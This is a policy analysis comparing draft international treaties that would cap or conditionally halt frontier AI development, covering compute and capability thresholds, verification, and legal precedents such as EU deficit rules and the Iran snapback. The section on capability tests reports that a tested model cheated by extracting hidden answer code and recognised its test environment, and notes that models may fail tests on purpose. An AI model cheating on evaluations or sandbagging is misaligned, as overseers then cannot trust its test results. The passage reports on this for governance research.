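Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence*, drafts a complete treaty. Its central article bans AI systems above 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute. For systems between 10²¹ and 10²⁴ FLOP, developers would have to show that they follow safeguards such as security rules and outside audits. States would also have to prohibit human-level AI and superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people in most or all fields, however much compute they needed. Each state would build and test an emergency plan for stopping a dangerous training run.

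The ban covers developing, possessing and using systems above the cap. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴, so anyone running either model in a member state would be breaking the treaty. The treaty would take effect 60 days after the second ratification. It could therefore start quickly, but two small countries without an AI industry could bring it into force without binding anyone who mattered. The Montreal Protocol's share-of-consumption rule prevented this.

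Even this text leaves some work for later. The parties would promise to negotiate in good faith on an international agency, inspections by independent evaluators and an end to the AI arms race, so the ban would apply before anyone outside a government could check compliance.

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute put verification first. The United States and China would lead the agreement through an executive council, which could admit other powers. Training above 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal, and runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring by the coalition's authorities. People could keep using existing models. Governments would track down the world's AI chips and put any cluster larger than the equivalent of 16 H100s in a monitored facility. Sixteen of these widely used AI chips cost about $500,000 in 2025.

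The agreement also restricts research on better training methods. Scher and colleagues dislike this restriction but argue that AI would otherwise keep improving within the compute limit. If members found a country building superintelligence, they could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, use force. Only the executive council could adopt amendments, and it would need consensus, so at first either the United States or China could block any change. Every other party could only recommend amendments.

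Both texts also contain a threshold, but crossing it would end the restrictions. Miotti would allow the agency to lift the ban if it found compelling evidence that people could build human-level AI and superintelligence safely. Scher and colleagues suggest that restrictions might last for decades, until researchers had spent years solving problems of alignment, the task of making AI reliably pursue the goals its makers intend. Under the conditional treaty, by contrast, development continues until an institute finds danger. Doubtful evidence would therefore keep the restrictions in place under these two texts but would not stop development under the conditional treaty.

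### Why some authors refuse to wait

Miotti argues that action is urgent because companies know their systems could be very dangerous but cannot stop racing one another, and progress in safety has fallen far behind. He cites Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who told the US Senate in 2023 that AI capable of enabling biological weapons was likely within two or three years. These are reasons to act soon, but they do not show why a treaty with a threshold would fail.

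Scher and colleagues argue that nobody can reliably predict when a system will gain a dangerous ability, so a limit meant to start just in time might start too late. Once a developer has trained a dangerous model, governments have to control its use as well as further training. Running a model usually takes far less computing power than training it, and Scher and colleagues expect that controls on running models would have to be more invasive than controls on training. A model that could do AI research could also weaken any limit on chips by finding training methods that need less computing power.

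Delay also makes it harder to see what others are doing. Chips spread to more owners, and governments that recognise the military value of AI may build secret data centres. The compute needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 8,100 chips to train today could be trained with 100 in four years. A single discovery can bring several years' worth of progress at once. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to almost two years of progress at the usual rate.

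These arguments matter to the signing calculation, in which a state put the chance of danger at 10 per cent, a halt cost 100 and the standing duties cost 2. Deferring avoids the halt in the nine cases out of ten where the danger never comes, an expected saving of 90, or 88 after the standing duties. The expected loss is a tenth of the value of the protection lost by halting late, so the state should defer unless that protection is worth more than 880.

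Suppose that an early halt prevents harm worth 2,000 and a late one prevents only half of it. Halting now is worth 0.1 × 2,000 − 100 = 100. Deferring is worth 0.1 × (1,000 − 100) − 2 = 88, so the state should act at once. But if a late halt works as well as an early one, deferring is better by 88 however large the harm is. Scher and colleagues often emphasise that a 10 per cent chance of human extinction is unacceptable, but that alone does not defeat a deferred treaty. Their stronger objection is that a late halt would not work.

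Their objections apply more strongly to some drafts than to others. If governments start tracking chips and auditing developers on the first day, as Scholefield and colleagues recommend, they are less likely to be surprised by secret data centres, and tests during training may catch a dangerous model before it is finished. The 2024 version of the conditional treaty had no such duties, and neither does the plan from Forethought. None of the deferred drafts would slow the improvement in training methods, so any compute threshold would have to be lowered repeatedly or replaced with another measure. Under every design, it is also doubtful whether parties would stop when the time came.

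Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for their agreement does not exist, and they outline a gradual route to the agreement. The United States and China would begin with a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and other critical infrastructure. They would also start tracking chips and researching ways to verify limits. Later they would open secure channels between senior officials, exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential systems and give notice of large training runs. These measures are close to the standing duties of a deferred treaty, but the next step depends on growing political will, whereas a threshold-triggered treaty would already include that step.

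### Where governments stood in late 2026

On 25 September 2026, after a summit between presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Four days later, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026).

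According to these accounts, neither arrangement contains a binding duty that would take effect later. The dialogue commits the two governments to talk but sets no limit that would start at an agreed warning sign. The accord has no legal force, and China could not rely on it anyway because it is between a president and companies.

Both could still supply parts of a treaty. The incident channel resembles one of the later steps that Scher and colleagues describe, and advance notice of large training runs would be a natural next subject. The companies that signed the accord have already accepted outside auditors in principle, so the conditional treaty's audits would add less to their costs. The dialogue could also produce shared warning signs before the two governments were ready to agree on a limit. Scher and colleagues suggest that the governments develop common standards for testing whether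 AI helps people make biological and other weapons of mass destruction. If both used the same test, they would already have settled much of the argument about a future threshold.

Public concern has grown since researchers wrote the earliest of these drafts. In 2023, hundreds of prominent people signed a statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. In late 2025, tens of thousands signed a call to prohibit superintelligence until the public strongly supports it and scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely. The signatories chose themselves, so the numbers do not measure public opinion, but they suggest that the danger is getting more attention, which makes deferral less attractive.

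Some governments that would have refused a binding limit can accept one once they are more concerned. In the earlier example, a state would halt at once only if it put the chance of danger above two-thirds, and alarm can push its estimate past that. Greater concern does not by itself make waiting worse, because that depends on how well a late halt works. Concern may also fade, as attention to an incident usually does. While it lasts, negotiators can probably obtain more demanding standing duties, such as chip tracking, inspections and audits, and write the later limit into the same text. An immediate cap would require Washington and Beijing to commit to far more than the talks they promised in September.

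| Draft | Binds on the first day | Waits | Who decides | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cass-Beggs and colleagues, 2024 | Objective, principles and meetings | A safety protocol, then the costs of its upper tiers | States ratify the protocol, and a council sets the tiers on scientific advice | Licences, confinement to a joint laboratory, or prohibition |
| Villalobos and Maas, 2024 | Firm duties on agreed points, with verification | Disputed subjects, on a list of required protocols | The conference of the parties negotiates, and each state ratifies | Specific limits, with market access as a possible incentive |
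| Conditional AI Safety Treaty, 2024 | A promise to halt later | The halt | AI safety institutes | States stop potentially unsafe training |
| Scholefield and colleagues, 2025 | Oversight of computing power, and audits of developers above a compute threshold | The pause | AI safety institutes, with states enforcing their findings | States pause the model's development |
| Forethought | An American promise | The pause and all the bargaining | A panel of experts | A one-month pause and a convention to draft treaties |
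| Miotti, 2023 | A ban above a compute cap, and safeguards below it | The agency, outside inspections and talks on the arms race | States at first, then the agency | The cap can fall, or the agency can lift it after proof of safety |
| Scher and colleagues, 2025 | A training ban, chip monitoring and limits on research | Only the relaxation of the limits | The executive council, initially the United States and China | Restrictions continue until the risks are under control, possibly for decades |

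## Setting the threshold: what to measure, who decides and how early

A threshold that is too low makes governments pay for protection before they believe they need it, while one that is too high delays protection until after the harm. Most of the drafts that defer a duty leave the exact threshold to an institute, a council or a panel, but these bodies still need something to measure.

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) gives criteria for when governments should relax a limit on AI, and two of them also suit a condition that would start one. A condition is accurate if it tracks the real level of risk, and verifiable if every party can tell without argument, from evidence they all trust, when it has been met. The two usually conflict, because the things that matter most, such as progress in safety research, are hard to measure. Companies with money at stake will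 also try to satisfy the letter of a condition whatever its purpose. A developer close to a threshold has reason to make its model look weaker than it is, while a rival that lags behind will want the leader declared to have crossed it.

### Training compute

Most proposals start with training compute because officials can count it. Few companies make AI chips, cloud companies can refuse access to them, and an auditor can work out how many operations a training run used. More compute has also tended to produce more capable models, although this is only an observed pattern.

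Scholefield and colleagues collected the thresholds that researchers and campaigners have proposed. The table compares these, and two from legislation and government orders, with estimates of the computation used to train two models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimated in June 2025 that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train GPT-4. The RAND Forecasting Initiative estimated in September 2025 that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train Grok 4.

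| Line, in FLOP | Who chose it | GPT-4 as a multiple of the line | Grok 4 as a multiple of the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | Miotti, for safeguards | 20,000 | 500,000 |
| 10²³ | The campaigner Tolga Bilge, for moving work to a joint laboratory | 200 | 5,000 |
| 10²⁴ | The researcher Robert Trager and others, for regulation, and Miotti, for a ban | 20 | 500 |
| 10²⁵ | The campaign group PauseAI, and the EU AI Act | 2 | 50 |
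| 10²⁶ | A US executive order, since revoked, for reporting | 0.2 | 5 |

Several of these proposals were for immediate limits, so a line below existing models suited them. A treaty designed to defer a halt can't use such a line to trigger it. In the signing calculation, a state that put the chance of danger at 10 per cent valued a deferred halt at +3, because it expected the halt to take effect only one time in ten. If existing models are already over the line, the state loses 100 at once from the halt and 2 from the standing duties, in return for an expected benefit of 15. The treaty is then worth −87 to the state, which will refuse to sign, just as it refused an immediate halt. The line could still trigger reports and tests, which a deferred treaty requires from the beginning anyway.

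AI models can soon cross a threshold set above the current frontier. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) put the frontier at about 10²⁵ FLOP in March of that year. It describes a threshold of 10²⁶ as covering new abilities that are hard to predict, and warns that frontier models may already be dangerous. A threshold of 10²⁴ would be the most cautious but might burden harmless models. By September, on the RAND estimate, Grok 4 was at five times the 10²⁶ threshold. If governments had signed a treaty with that threshold in March, a model would probably have crossed it before enough of them had ratified the treaty.

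Training compute rose 25-fold in the 28 months between the releases of GPT-4 and Grok 4. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but if that pace continued, a threshold set at ten times the largest run to date would be reached in about 20 months. Drafters could instead set the threshold at ten times the largest run on the day the treaty takes effect, but a developer could then raise it by rushing to complete a huge run before that day. The ozone treaty prevented this kind of manoeuvre by using a past baseline.

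Whoever updates the threshold will face pressure both to raise it and to lower it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast that 165 models would exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 would exceed 10²⁶. Regulators with that many models to check would want to raise the threshold. Better training methods are a reason to lower it, because if the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling by about two-thirds a year, an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today will take about 4 × 10²⁴ in three years. Miotti proposes that the parties review the thresholds in Geneva at least once a year. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, whom Scholefield and colleagues cite, suggest revising them as often as every couple of months. A conference of governments could hardly work that fast, so the power to revise the thresholds would have to go to a technical body.

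Developers can also get round a limit on training compute. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists four ways to build a highly capable model below the limit: fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing parts of other models, expanding a model, or using more computing power when the model runs. The last needs no extra training, because the model reasons for longer or attempts a problem many times. In Ansari's example, an ability that would take 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10²⁴ with enough computation at run time. None of the European, American and British measures that Ansari compares attaches a duty to run-time computation. Training compute is therefore useful for choosing which models to test, but it is a poor basis for halting one.

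### Capability tests

A test of what a model can do comes closer to measuring the danger itself, but the score depends on decisions that a treaty's parties could dispute. In June 2026 METR (2026), a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways. If a treaty's costly duty started at a horizon of 40 hours, about one working week, or at 100, whether it applied could depend on which calculation the parties accepted.

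| How METR treated cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval | Against a 40-hour line | Against a 100-hour line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Below | Below |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Above | Below |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given | Above | Above |

Each method would cause problems in a treaty. Counting cheating as failure lowers the scores of models that cheat more, so a developer near the threshold would benefit from a model that cheats. Counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Excluding attempts that involved cheating left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most. METR also thinks the wording of instructions influences how often a model cheats, so the parties would have to agree on the wording too.

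METR did not regard any of the three figures as robust. It relied on other test scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its competitors. This approach is reasonable in a report, but a government facing an expensive halt would contest it.

The tests also include few hard tasks. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that only five of METR's 228 tasks were designed to take a skilled person 16 hours or more, which makes scores in that range unstable. A treaty with a threshold at 100 hours would need longer tasks, and people would have to do them first to establish how long they take. Fifty tasks of 100 hours each, with three people attempting each one, would need 15,000 hours of skilled work, or about eight years of full-time work for one person. Drafters could make preparing and timing these tasks one of the treaty's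 standing duties, so that the test exists before anyone needs it.

Models may also recognise that they are being tested, and could then behave better than usual or fail on purpose. METR observed substantial awareness of this kind in GPT-5.6 Sol, which reasoned about its test environment. METR found it reassuring that this model misbehaved openly, because OpenAI had been able to detect the problems. If later models misbehaved much less, METR might worry more, since those models could have learned to avoid detection. It thinks nobody can settle this by testing before release without deep access to a company's internal systems.

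This weakens Luca Righetti's point that a model that does badly on a test of a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, because that follows only if the model tried.

Righetti suggests starting from the evidence that would convince policymakers and designing tests to produce it. His hypothetical example is a randomised trial of whether people without expertise could make a biological weapon. Such a trial would measure the danger much more directly than a biology quiz, but it would take time, and the model being tested might be in use before the results came.

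Miotti and a co-author, Akash Wasil, would instead require developers to show that their models are safe, though they accept that developers cannot yet fully explain how a system reaches its conclusions. If a treaty presumes that every model above a line is dangerous until its developer proves otherwise, it defers this burden only until a model reaches the line. A state that wanted to accept the burden only after a clear warning would see little difference from an immediate limit.

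### Economic signs and serious incidents

Forethought's expert panel would consult figures on investment and the wider economy. A single developer can't easily fake these, and governments already collect many of them. But they change late and for many reasons. Statisticians publish economic growth figures months after the events they describe and then revise them, and investors may invest in AI because they hope it will become powerful.

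The share of AI research that AI itself performs should give an earlier warning, because automated research could speed up later advances. METR judged that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research. Such a judgement would be hard to turn into a treaty threshold. A company whose AI writes 90 per cent of its code while people choose every experiment could report a high or low share, depending on how it counts. It would also hold the records, so other governments would need inspectors to check its figure.

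A serious incident is easier for the public to understand, but incidents are too common for each one to trigger a costly duty. Finke cites a database that lists 370 incidents in 2025, about one a day, with 211 attributed to malicious actors. The treaty would have to state how many deaths or how much damage counts as serious. Existing liability rules offer a way to value damage, but Finke notes that people may disagree about whether to blame the AI or its user, owner or manufacturer.

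Finke also warns that someone who wanted to keep limits on AI in place could cause incidents deliberately. If an incident triggered a limit, a country with no advanced AI industry might cause one to stop the leaders, and a company would have a strong reason to hide a real one. An incident also works as a warning only if people can recover from it. A leak that harms a few hundred people might usefully trigger a duty, but a pandemic would trigger it too late.

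### Who declares a crossing

None of these measures removes the need for judgement, so the treaty has to specify whose judgement counts. The Vienna ozone convention required action "should it be found" that an activity was harmful, but did not specify who would make that finding.

Developers know their models best but have a conflict of interest. Outside testers are more independent, although less than they may appear. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published account. METR says it changed no conclusions in response and understood the review to cover only confidential material. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on non-public information, and METR tells readers not to treat its evaluation as formal oversight. A treaty that relies on outside testers should therefore give them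 the right to report their findings to the parties without the developer's permission.

The parties could appoint a council of experts, as Finke suggests for relaxing limits, but they would have to choose its question carefully. If they asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe over the next 25 years, with and without the agreement, the experts might weigh unemployment differently from the governments or be more cautious. Governments would see this as losing control over the decision and might not join. A narrower question, such as whether a novice using a particular model could complete a listed set of steps, would leave less room for such differences. The parties would decide in advance what followed from each answer.

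The panel's decision rule also affects how often it errs. If each of nine experts has an 80 per cent chance of recognising a real crossing, and they judge independently, a majority will recognise it 98 per cent of the time. All nine will recognise it only 13 per cent of the time, and under a unanimity rule a party that appoints one stubborn member can block every finding. Real experts share data and training, so a majority would recognise fewer crossings than this calculation suggests, but unanimity would still be a bad rule for anyone who fears a missed crossing. Finke expects that a survey of experts in the United States and China today would produce contradictory answers and no clear majority on most questions about AI risk.

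On these arguments, the candidates compare roughly as follows.

| Measure | Accuracy | Verifiability | Resistance to gaming | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Falls as methods improve | High, with good chip records | Medium | Choosing which models to test |
| Capability tests | High for a clearly described danger | Medium, because of disputes about scoring | Low if models recognise tests | Main evidence for the costly duty |
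| Economic figures | Low, and late | High | High | Background for a panel |
| Research automation | Fairly high | Low without inspections | Low | Early warning |
| Serious incident | High for that kind of harm, but late | Medium | Low | Back-up trigger |
| Expert panel | High with full access | Medium | Depends on who appoints it | Declaring the crossing |

### Cooperation when nobody knows where the danger begins

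Even when a treaty sets an exact threshold, governments remain unsure where the real danger lies. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested how 400 students, in groups of ten, cooperated under that kind of uncertainty. Each student could buy up to ten poker chips at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each. Every chip bought paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought fewer chips than a threshold, each member lost €15. Before buying, the students announced a group target and a personal pledge, neither of which was binding.

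When the students knew that the threshold was 150 chips, eight of ten groups reached it. All ten groups reached it when the threshold was still known but the loss could be anywhere from €10 to €20. When the threshold could be any number from 100 to 200, the groups bought an average of only 77 chips. One group reduced its chance of the loss to 93 per cent, and the other nine were certain to suffer it. When both the loss and the threshold were uncertain, three groups reduced their chance to between 80 and 91 per cent. The four groups that had reduced their chance all suffered the loss after a spinning wheel set the threshold.

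The reason is in the arithmetic. If the threshold is equally likely to fall anywhere in a range of R chips, one more chip within that range lowers a student's chance of losing €15 by 1/R. The chip costs €1 and also pays its buyer €0.05. Buying it is worthwhile for a selfish player only if

15/R + 0.05 ≥ 1,

so R must be no more than about 15.8. With a range of 100, a chip that costs €1 is worth only €0.20 to its buyer, although it is worth €2 to the whole group. Everyone would like the others to pay.

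In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) then tested whether behaviour changes at that point, using 500 students and five settings.

| Threshold, in chips | Value of an extra chip to its buyer | Groups that avoided the loss | Students who bought at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150, known | Decides the outcome if the others buy enough | 8 of 10 | 98% |
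| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 4 of 10 for certain, and the rest had at least a 30% chance | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | None | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | None | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | None, though one group had a 7% chance | 18% |

Cooperation collapsed between a range of 10 and a range of 20, as the theory predicted. The results for the known threshold and the widest range exactly match the 2012 results, so the two papers may report the same groups for these settings. If so, the matching results do not independently confirm each other.

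In these games the students faced the same uncertainty throughout, whereas governments can learn as they go. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) reports a game that 240 people played in groups of six over ten rounds. Each player had 40 Australian dollars, could pay in up to $4 a round, and would lose 90 per cent of whatever remained if the group missed the threshold. Groups that knew the threshold was $120 had a 90 per cent chance of success, while those told only that it lay between $0 and $240 had a 42 per cent chance. Some groups received a surprise warning halfway through that narrowed the range. Narrowing it to between $84 and $156 made no difference (a 38 per cent chance), but narrowing it to between $108 and $132 raised the chance to 61 per cent.

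With only ten groups in each setting, the improvement from 42 to 61 per cent could be due to chance. Even with the narrow warning, only two groups paid the $132 that guaranteed safety, although it would have cost each player just $2 more than an equal share of $120.

The effect of uncertainty on cooperation should carry over to treaties better than the exact numbers. A group can tolerate a wider range of uncertainty when it has more to lose. If each student had stood to lose €150, the same calculation would allow a range of about 158 chips. Governments could therefore cooperate under much more uncertainty if they saw a danger as catastrophic, though few see a danger that way while it gets little attention. The students were also equals playing for small sums, while a few states would bear most of the cost of a halt on AI.

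Unlike doubt about where the danger begins, doubt about how bad a disaster would be did not hurt cooperation, so the standing research duties should concentrate on finding where the danger begins. A precise threshold in the text can't settle that question, and a government that thinks the real danger is far away will still be tempted to break the limit once it takes effect. Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that when the threat of disaster is too uncertain to deter countries, they need to create their own penalties, such as the ozone treaty's trade restrictions.

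### How much changes while governments respond

Some time will pass between the moment a model crosses a threshold and the moment governments comply with the duty that follows. The UK AI Security Institute estimated in May 2026 that time horizons were doubling about every four months. If that continued, the horizon would grow during a lag of L months by a factor of

2^(L/4).

This is an extrapolation, and the trend may slow or stop. The table also shows what would happen if each doubling took eight months.

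| Lag from crossing to compliance | Growth if horizons double every 4 months | Growth if horizons double every 8 months |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2 times | 1.4 times |
| 8 months | 4 times | 2 times |
| 12 months | 8 times | 2.8 times |
| 30 months | About 180 times | About 13 times |

The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 came thirty months after the Vienna Convention of March 1985, one of the fastest sequences in environmental law. Finke points out that ozone depletion was slow and roughly linear, whereas AI development is fast and exponential. If negotiators waited until a threshold was crossed before writing a protocol, and then also took thirty months, they could be regulating models with 180 times the time horizon of the one that crossed it.

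A drafter can use the formula in reverse to find the threshold. Suppose, for illustration, that the danger begins at a horizon of 400 hours. With a lag of 8 months, the threshold has to be 100 hours. With a lag of 30 months, it has to be about 2 hours. That is far below even the lowest estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the treaty could no longer defer anything.

Shortening the lag therefore helps as much as improving the forecast. An 8-month lag might consist of three months of testing, one month for the panel and four months for governments to pass the necessary laws. If governments passed those laws when they ratified the treaty, the lag could fall to four months. The threshold could then be 200 hours instead of 100, and the costly duty would start four months later.

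METR's figures for GPT-5.6 Sol depend on how cheating is scored, and the highest is about 24 times the lowest. That is roughly four and a half doublings, so at the current pace the choice of scoring method could move the date a threshold is crossed by 18 months.

### False alarms, missed crossings and two-stage thresholds

Barrett and Dannenberg warn that early signs of a natural tipping point can be false, fail to appear, or come too late to act on. AI tests share these problems, and when few models are dangerous, most alarms will be false. Suppose 2 of 100 powerful models are dangerous, and a test flags 90 per cent of the dangerous models and 10 per cent of the safe ones. On average it would flag 1.8 dangerous models and 9.8 safe ones, so about 16 per cent of its alarms would be correct.

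By the rule from the signing calculation, governments should halt a model on that evidence if the chance of danger exceeds the cost of halting divided by the harm avoided. If a halt costs 100 and avoids harm worth 150, the chance has to exceed 67 per cent, and one alarm is not enough. If the halt avoids harm worth 2,000, the chance only has to exceed 5 per cent, and governments should act on the first alarm.

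If an alarm also required a positive result on a second, independent test that was just as accurate, it would be right about 62 per cent of the time. But the two tests together would miss 19 per cent of dangerous models, compared with 10 per cent for one test, and running the second would lengthen the lag. A model that recognises tests might also pass both.

Governments will probably notice false alarms more than missed crossings, because companies can count the cost of a false alarm and complain about it, while a missed crossing stays invisible unless harm follows. Officials who hear only about false alarms are likely to raise the threshold after each one, until it is too high to give a warning. The treaty can counter this by requiring a published review of models that did not trigger an alarm as well as those that did.

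A two-stage threshold reduces the damage from both false alarms and missed dangers. The parties would set an early line that starts only closer testing, reporting and preparation. A false alarm at this stage would do little harm, so the line can be low. A later line, which needs stronger evidence, would start the halt. The early duties could apply to models trained with more than a set amount of compute, and a panel could use capability tests to decide on the halt. Miotti's draft has this form, but existing models are far above both of its lines.

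The distance between the lines determines how long governments have to prepare. If horizons double every four months, lines at 10 and 40 hours give eight months' notice. But that gap is smaller than the error in the tests. When METR counted cheating as failure, the interval for GPT-5.6 Sol ran from 5 to 40 hours, so the model could have been below the early line or already at the later one. Lines at 10 and 160 hours would leave more room for error and give 16 months' notice, provided the real danger began well above 160 hours.

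Hurlstone and colleagues describe modest experimental support for an intermediate target. In an earlier game with a known threshold, groups that also had to reach a lower target by the halfway point were somewhat more likely to reach the final one. Their contributions fell sharply after the intermediate target and then recovered, so governments may reduce their efforts once they have met their early duties.

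A serious incident could be a back-up trigger for the early stage. If an AI system caused harm that the tests had not predicted, the parties would have to investigate similar models and prepare for a halt, even if no model had crossed the compute threshold. Someone who staged an incident would gain little, because it would trigger only tests and meetings.

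## Writing what happens when the threshold is crossed

If the treaty leaves the next step to governments that would rather not take it, a panel's finding that a model has crossed the threshold may change nothing. The activation rule determines who can stop the duty from taking effect after the finding. Drafters can choose from four basic rules.

Suppose a treaty has 60 members, all vote, and a decision needs two-thirds, or 40 votes. A costly duty has fallen due, and 25 members don't want it to start.

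- Under an automatic rule, the duty follows from the finding alone. The 25 have nothing to vote on, so they will try to influence the finding, and anyone who can keep the panel from making one has a veto.
- If the duty starts only when a majority votes for it, the 25 win. The others have 35 votes and need 40. Any 21 members could have stopped it.
- If the duty starts unless a majority blocks it, the 25 lose, because they are now the ones who need 40 votes. Any 21 members who want the duty can keep it.
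- If the crossing only obliges the parties to hold a meeting, they still have to agree on the duty itself. Where the meeting decides by consensus, each of the 60 has a veto.

Governments have tried versions of all four, and real events have tested each of them.

### The European Union's deficit rules

Members of the European Union must keep government deficits below 3 per cent of GDP. In 2003 the European Commission, the Union's executive, could only recommend action against a state that broke this rule. The Council, made up of ministers from the member states, took the decisions, and the later steps needed two-thirds of the weighted votes, excluding those of the state concerned. A 1997 regulation allowed ten months between the reporting of a deficit and sanctions. The heads of government had promised to apply the rules strictly, but their resolution only "invited" the Council to impose sanctions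 every time.

The Council found an excessive deficit in Germany in January 2003 and in France in June. By November the Commission had concluded that neither had done enough, and it asked the Council to give both formal notice, the last step before sanctions. France would have had to improve its underlying budget balance by 1 per cent of GDP in 2004 and Germany by 0.8 per cent. The ministers voted on 25 November, but none of the proposals reached the required majority, according to the European Court of Justice's *Commission v Council* (2004).

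France could not vote on its own case, but France and Germany could vote on each other's. Only states that used the euro voted on the notices, and under the weights then in force they had 60 votes without France. A notice to France needed 40. Germany and Italy had ten each, so they could block it with the support of any third state, even Luxembourg, which had two. *The European Court of Justice and the Stability and Growth Pact* makes the more general point that states which may face the procedure are not neutral judges of it.

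The ministers then adopted conclusions of their own, holding both procedures "in abeyance" in return for promises from the two governments. The Commission challenged the conclusions in court, and the judges annulled them because the Council had rewritten its earlier recommendations without a proposal from the Commission and had limited its own power to act by tying it to what France and Germany had promised. The Commission also challenged the failed votes, but lost. According to the European Court of Justice's press summary, *Judgment of the Court of Justice in Case C-27/04* (2004), a vote that falls short of the majority is not a decision, so there is nothing to annul, and the procedure may stay suspended in practice. The Commission later concluded that it needed to take no further steps, given what the two governments had done since. When a duty needs a vote to start, a court may be able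 to strike down a bad decision, but it has much less power over a failure to decide.

In 2011 the European Union reversed the voting rule for sanctions on countries that use the euro, in order to trigger them "more automatically", in the words of a European Parliament summary. Under *Regulation (EU) No 1173/2011*, once the Council decides that a state has failed to correct its deficit, the Commission must recommend a fine of 0.2 per cent of GDP within 20 days. The fine stands unless a qualified majority of the Council rejects it within ten days, so a few allied states can no longer block it.

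But the regulation also let the Commission recommend that the Council reduce or cancel the fine, either because of exceptional economic circumstances or after a "reasoned request" from the state concerned. The regulation defined exceptional circumstances but not what made a request good enough.

The rule was first seriously tested in July 2016, when the Council of the European Union found that Spain and Portugal had not taken effective action. The fines would have been about €2.16 billion for Spain and €359 million for Portugal, and both governments asked for them to be reduced to zero. In *Council Implementing Decision (EU) 2017/2350* (2017), the Council accepted that no exceptional circumstances existed and rejected Portugal's argument that a fine would make its deficit harder to correct, since the amount was too small to do so. In *Council Implementing Decision (EU) 2017/2351* (2017),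 it noted that by one measure Spain had made no cumulative effort over three years in which the Council had asked for savings worth 3 per cent of GDP. The Council cancelled both fines anyway, citing past reforms and new commitments.

The European Commission's *Stability and Growth Pact* (2016) explains that the July finding legally obliged the Commission to propose a fine, and that the rules also allowed it to recommend cancelling one. The Council "was not bound by this recommendation, but chose to follow it". Spain and Portugal only had to persuade the Commission, so they never had to assemble a blocking majority in the Council.

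The outcome is defensible, because a fine leaves a government that has borrowed too much with even less money, and both countries had come through a severe crisis. But it shows the same time inconsistency as the cancelled exam. By August 2016 a fine could no longer change what Spain had borrowed between 2013 and 2015. It could only have made later governments take the threat more seriously, and those deciding had little reason to impose one for that purpose.

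### Snapback: sanctions that no veto could stop

In 2015 Iran agreed with six powers and the European Union to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The other governments wanted to be able to restore the sanctions if Iran broke the agreement. But a decision of the United Nations Security Council needs nine of the 15 votes, and any of the five permanent members can veto it. Russia or China would probably have vetoed new sanctions.

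The drafters solved this by having the Council vote on whether to continue the sanctions relief. Any state taking part in the deal could notify the Council of what it believed to be "significant non-performance" by another. According to the United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015), the Council then had 30 days to vote on a resolution to continue the relief. If no member proposed one within ten days, the Council's president had to. Unless the Council adopted it, six older sanctions resolutions would apply again from midnight after the thirtieth day. A veto would therefore bring the sanctions back instead of blocking them. No neutral body had to confirm the accusation, which made the trigger fast but easy to criticize.

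France, Germany and Britain triggered the snapback of UN sanctions on Iran on 28 August 2025. On 19 September, a resolution to continue sanctions relief received four votes in favour, nine against and two abstentions. It needed nine in favour, so it failed without a veto (Mishra, 2025, *UN Security Council rejects bid to continue Iran sanctions relief*). A week later, a Russian and Chinese proposal to extend the nuclear deal for six months failed by the same count (United Nations, *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*). The earlier sanctions resolutions took effect again on 28 September, including the demand that Iran suspend uranium enrichment. The UN Secretariat notified all member states and put the sanctions lists back online.

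Iran, Russia and China call the result "null and void". Their objections are of several kinds, and each corresponds to something the drafters left open:

- The Iranian Foreign Ministry (2025) argued that the three governments had bypassed the deal's own procedure for settling disputes. They replied, in the E3's *Letter dated 20 November 2025* (2025), that they had opened that procedure in January 2020. Britain's delegate went further, arguing that a notification was all the resolution required, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*.
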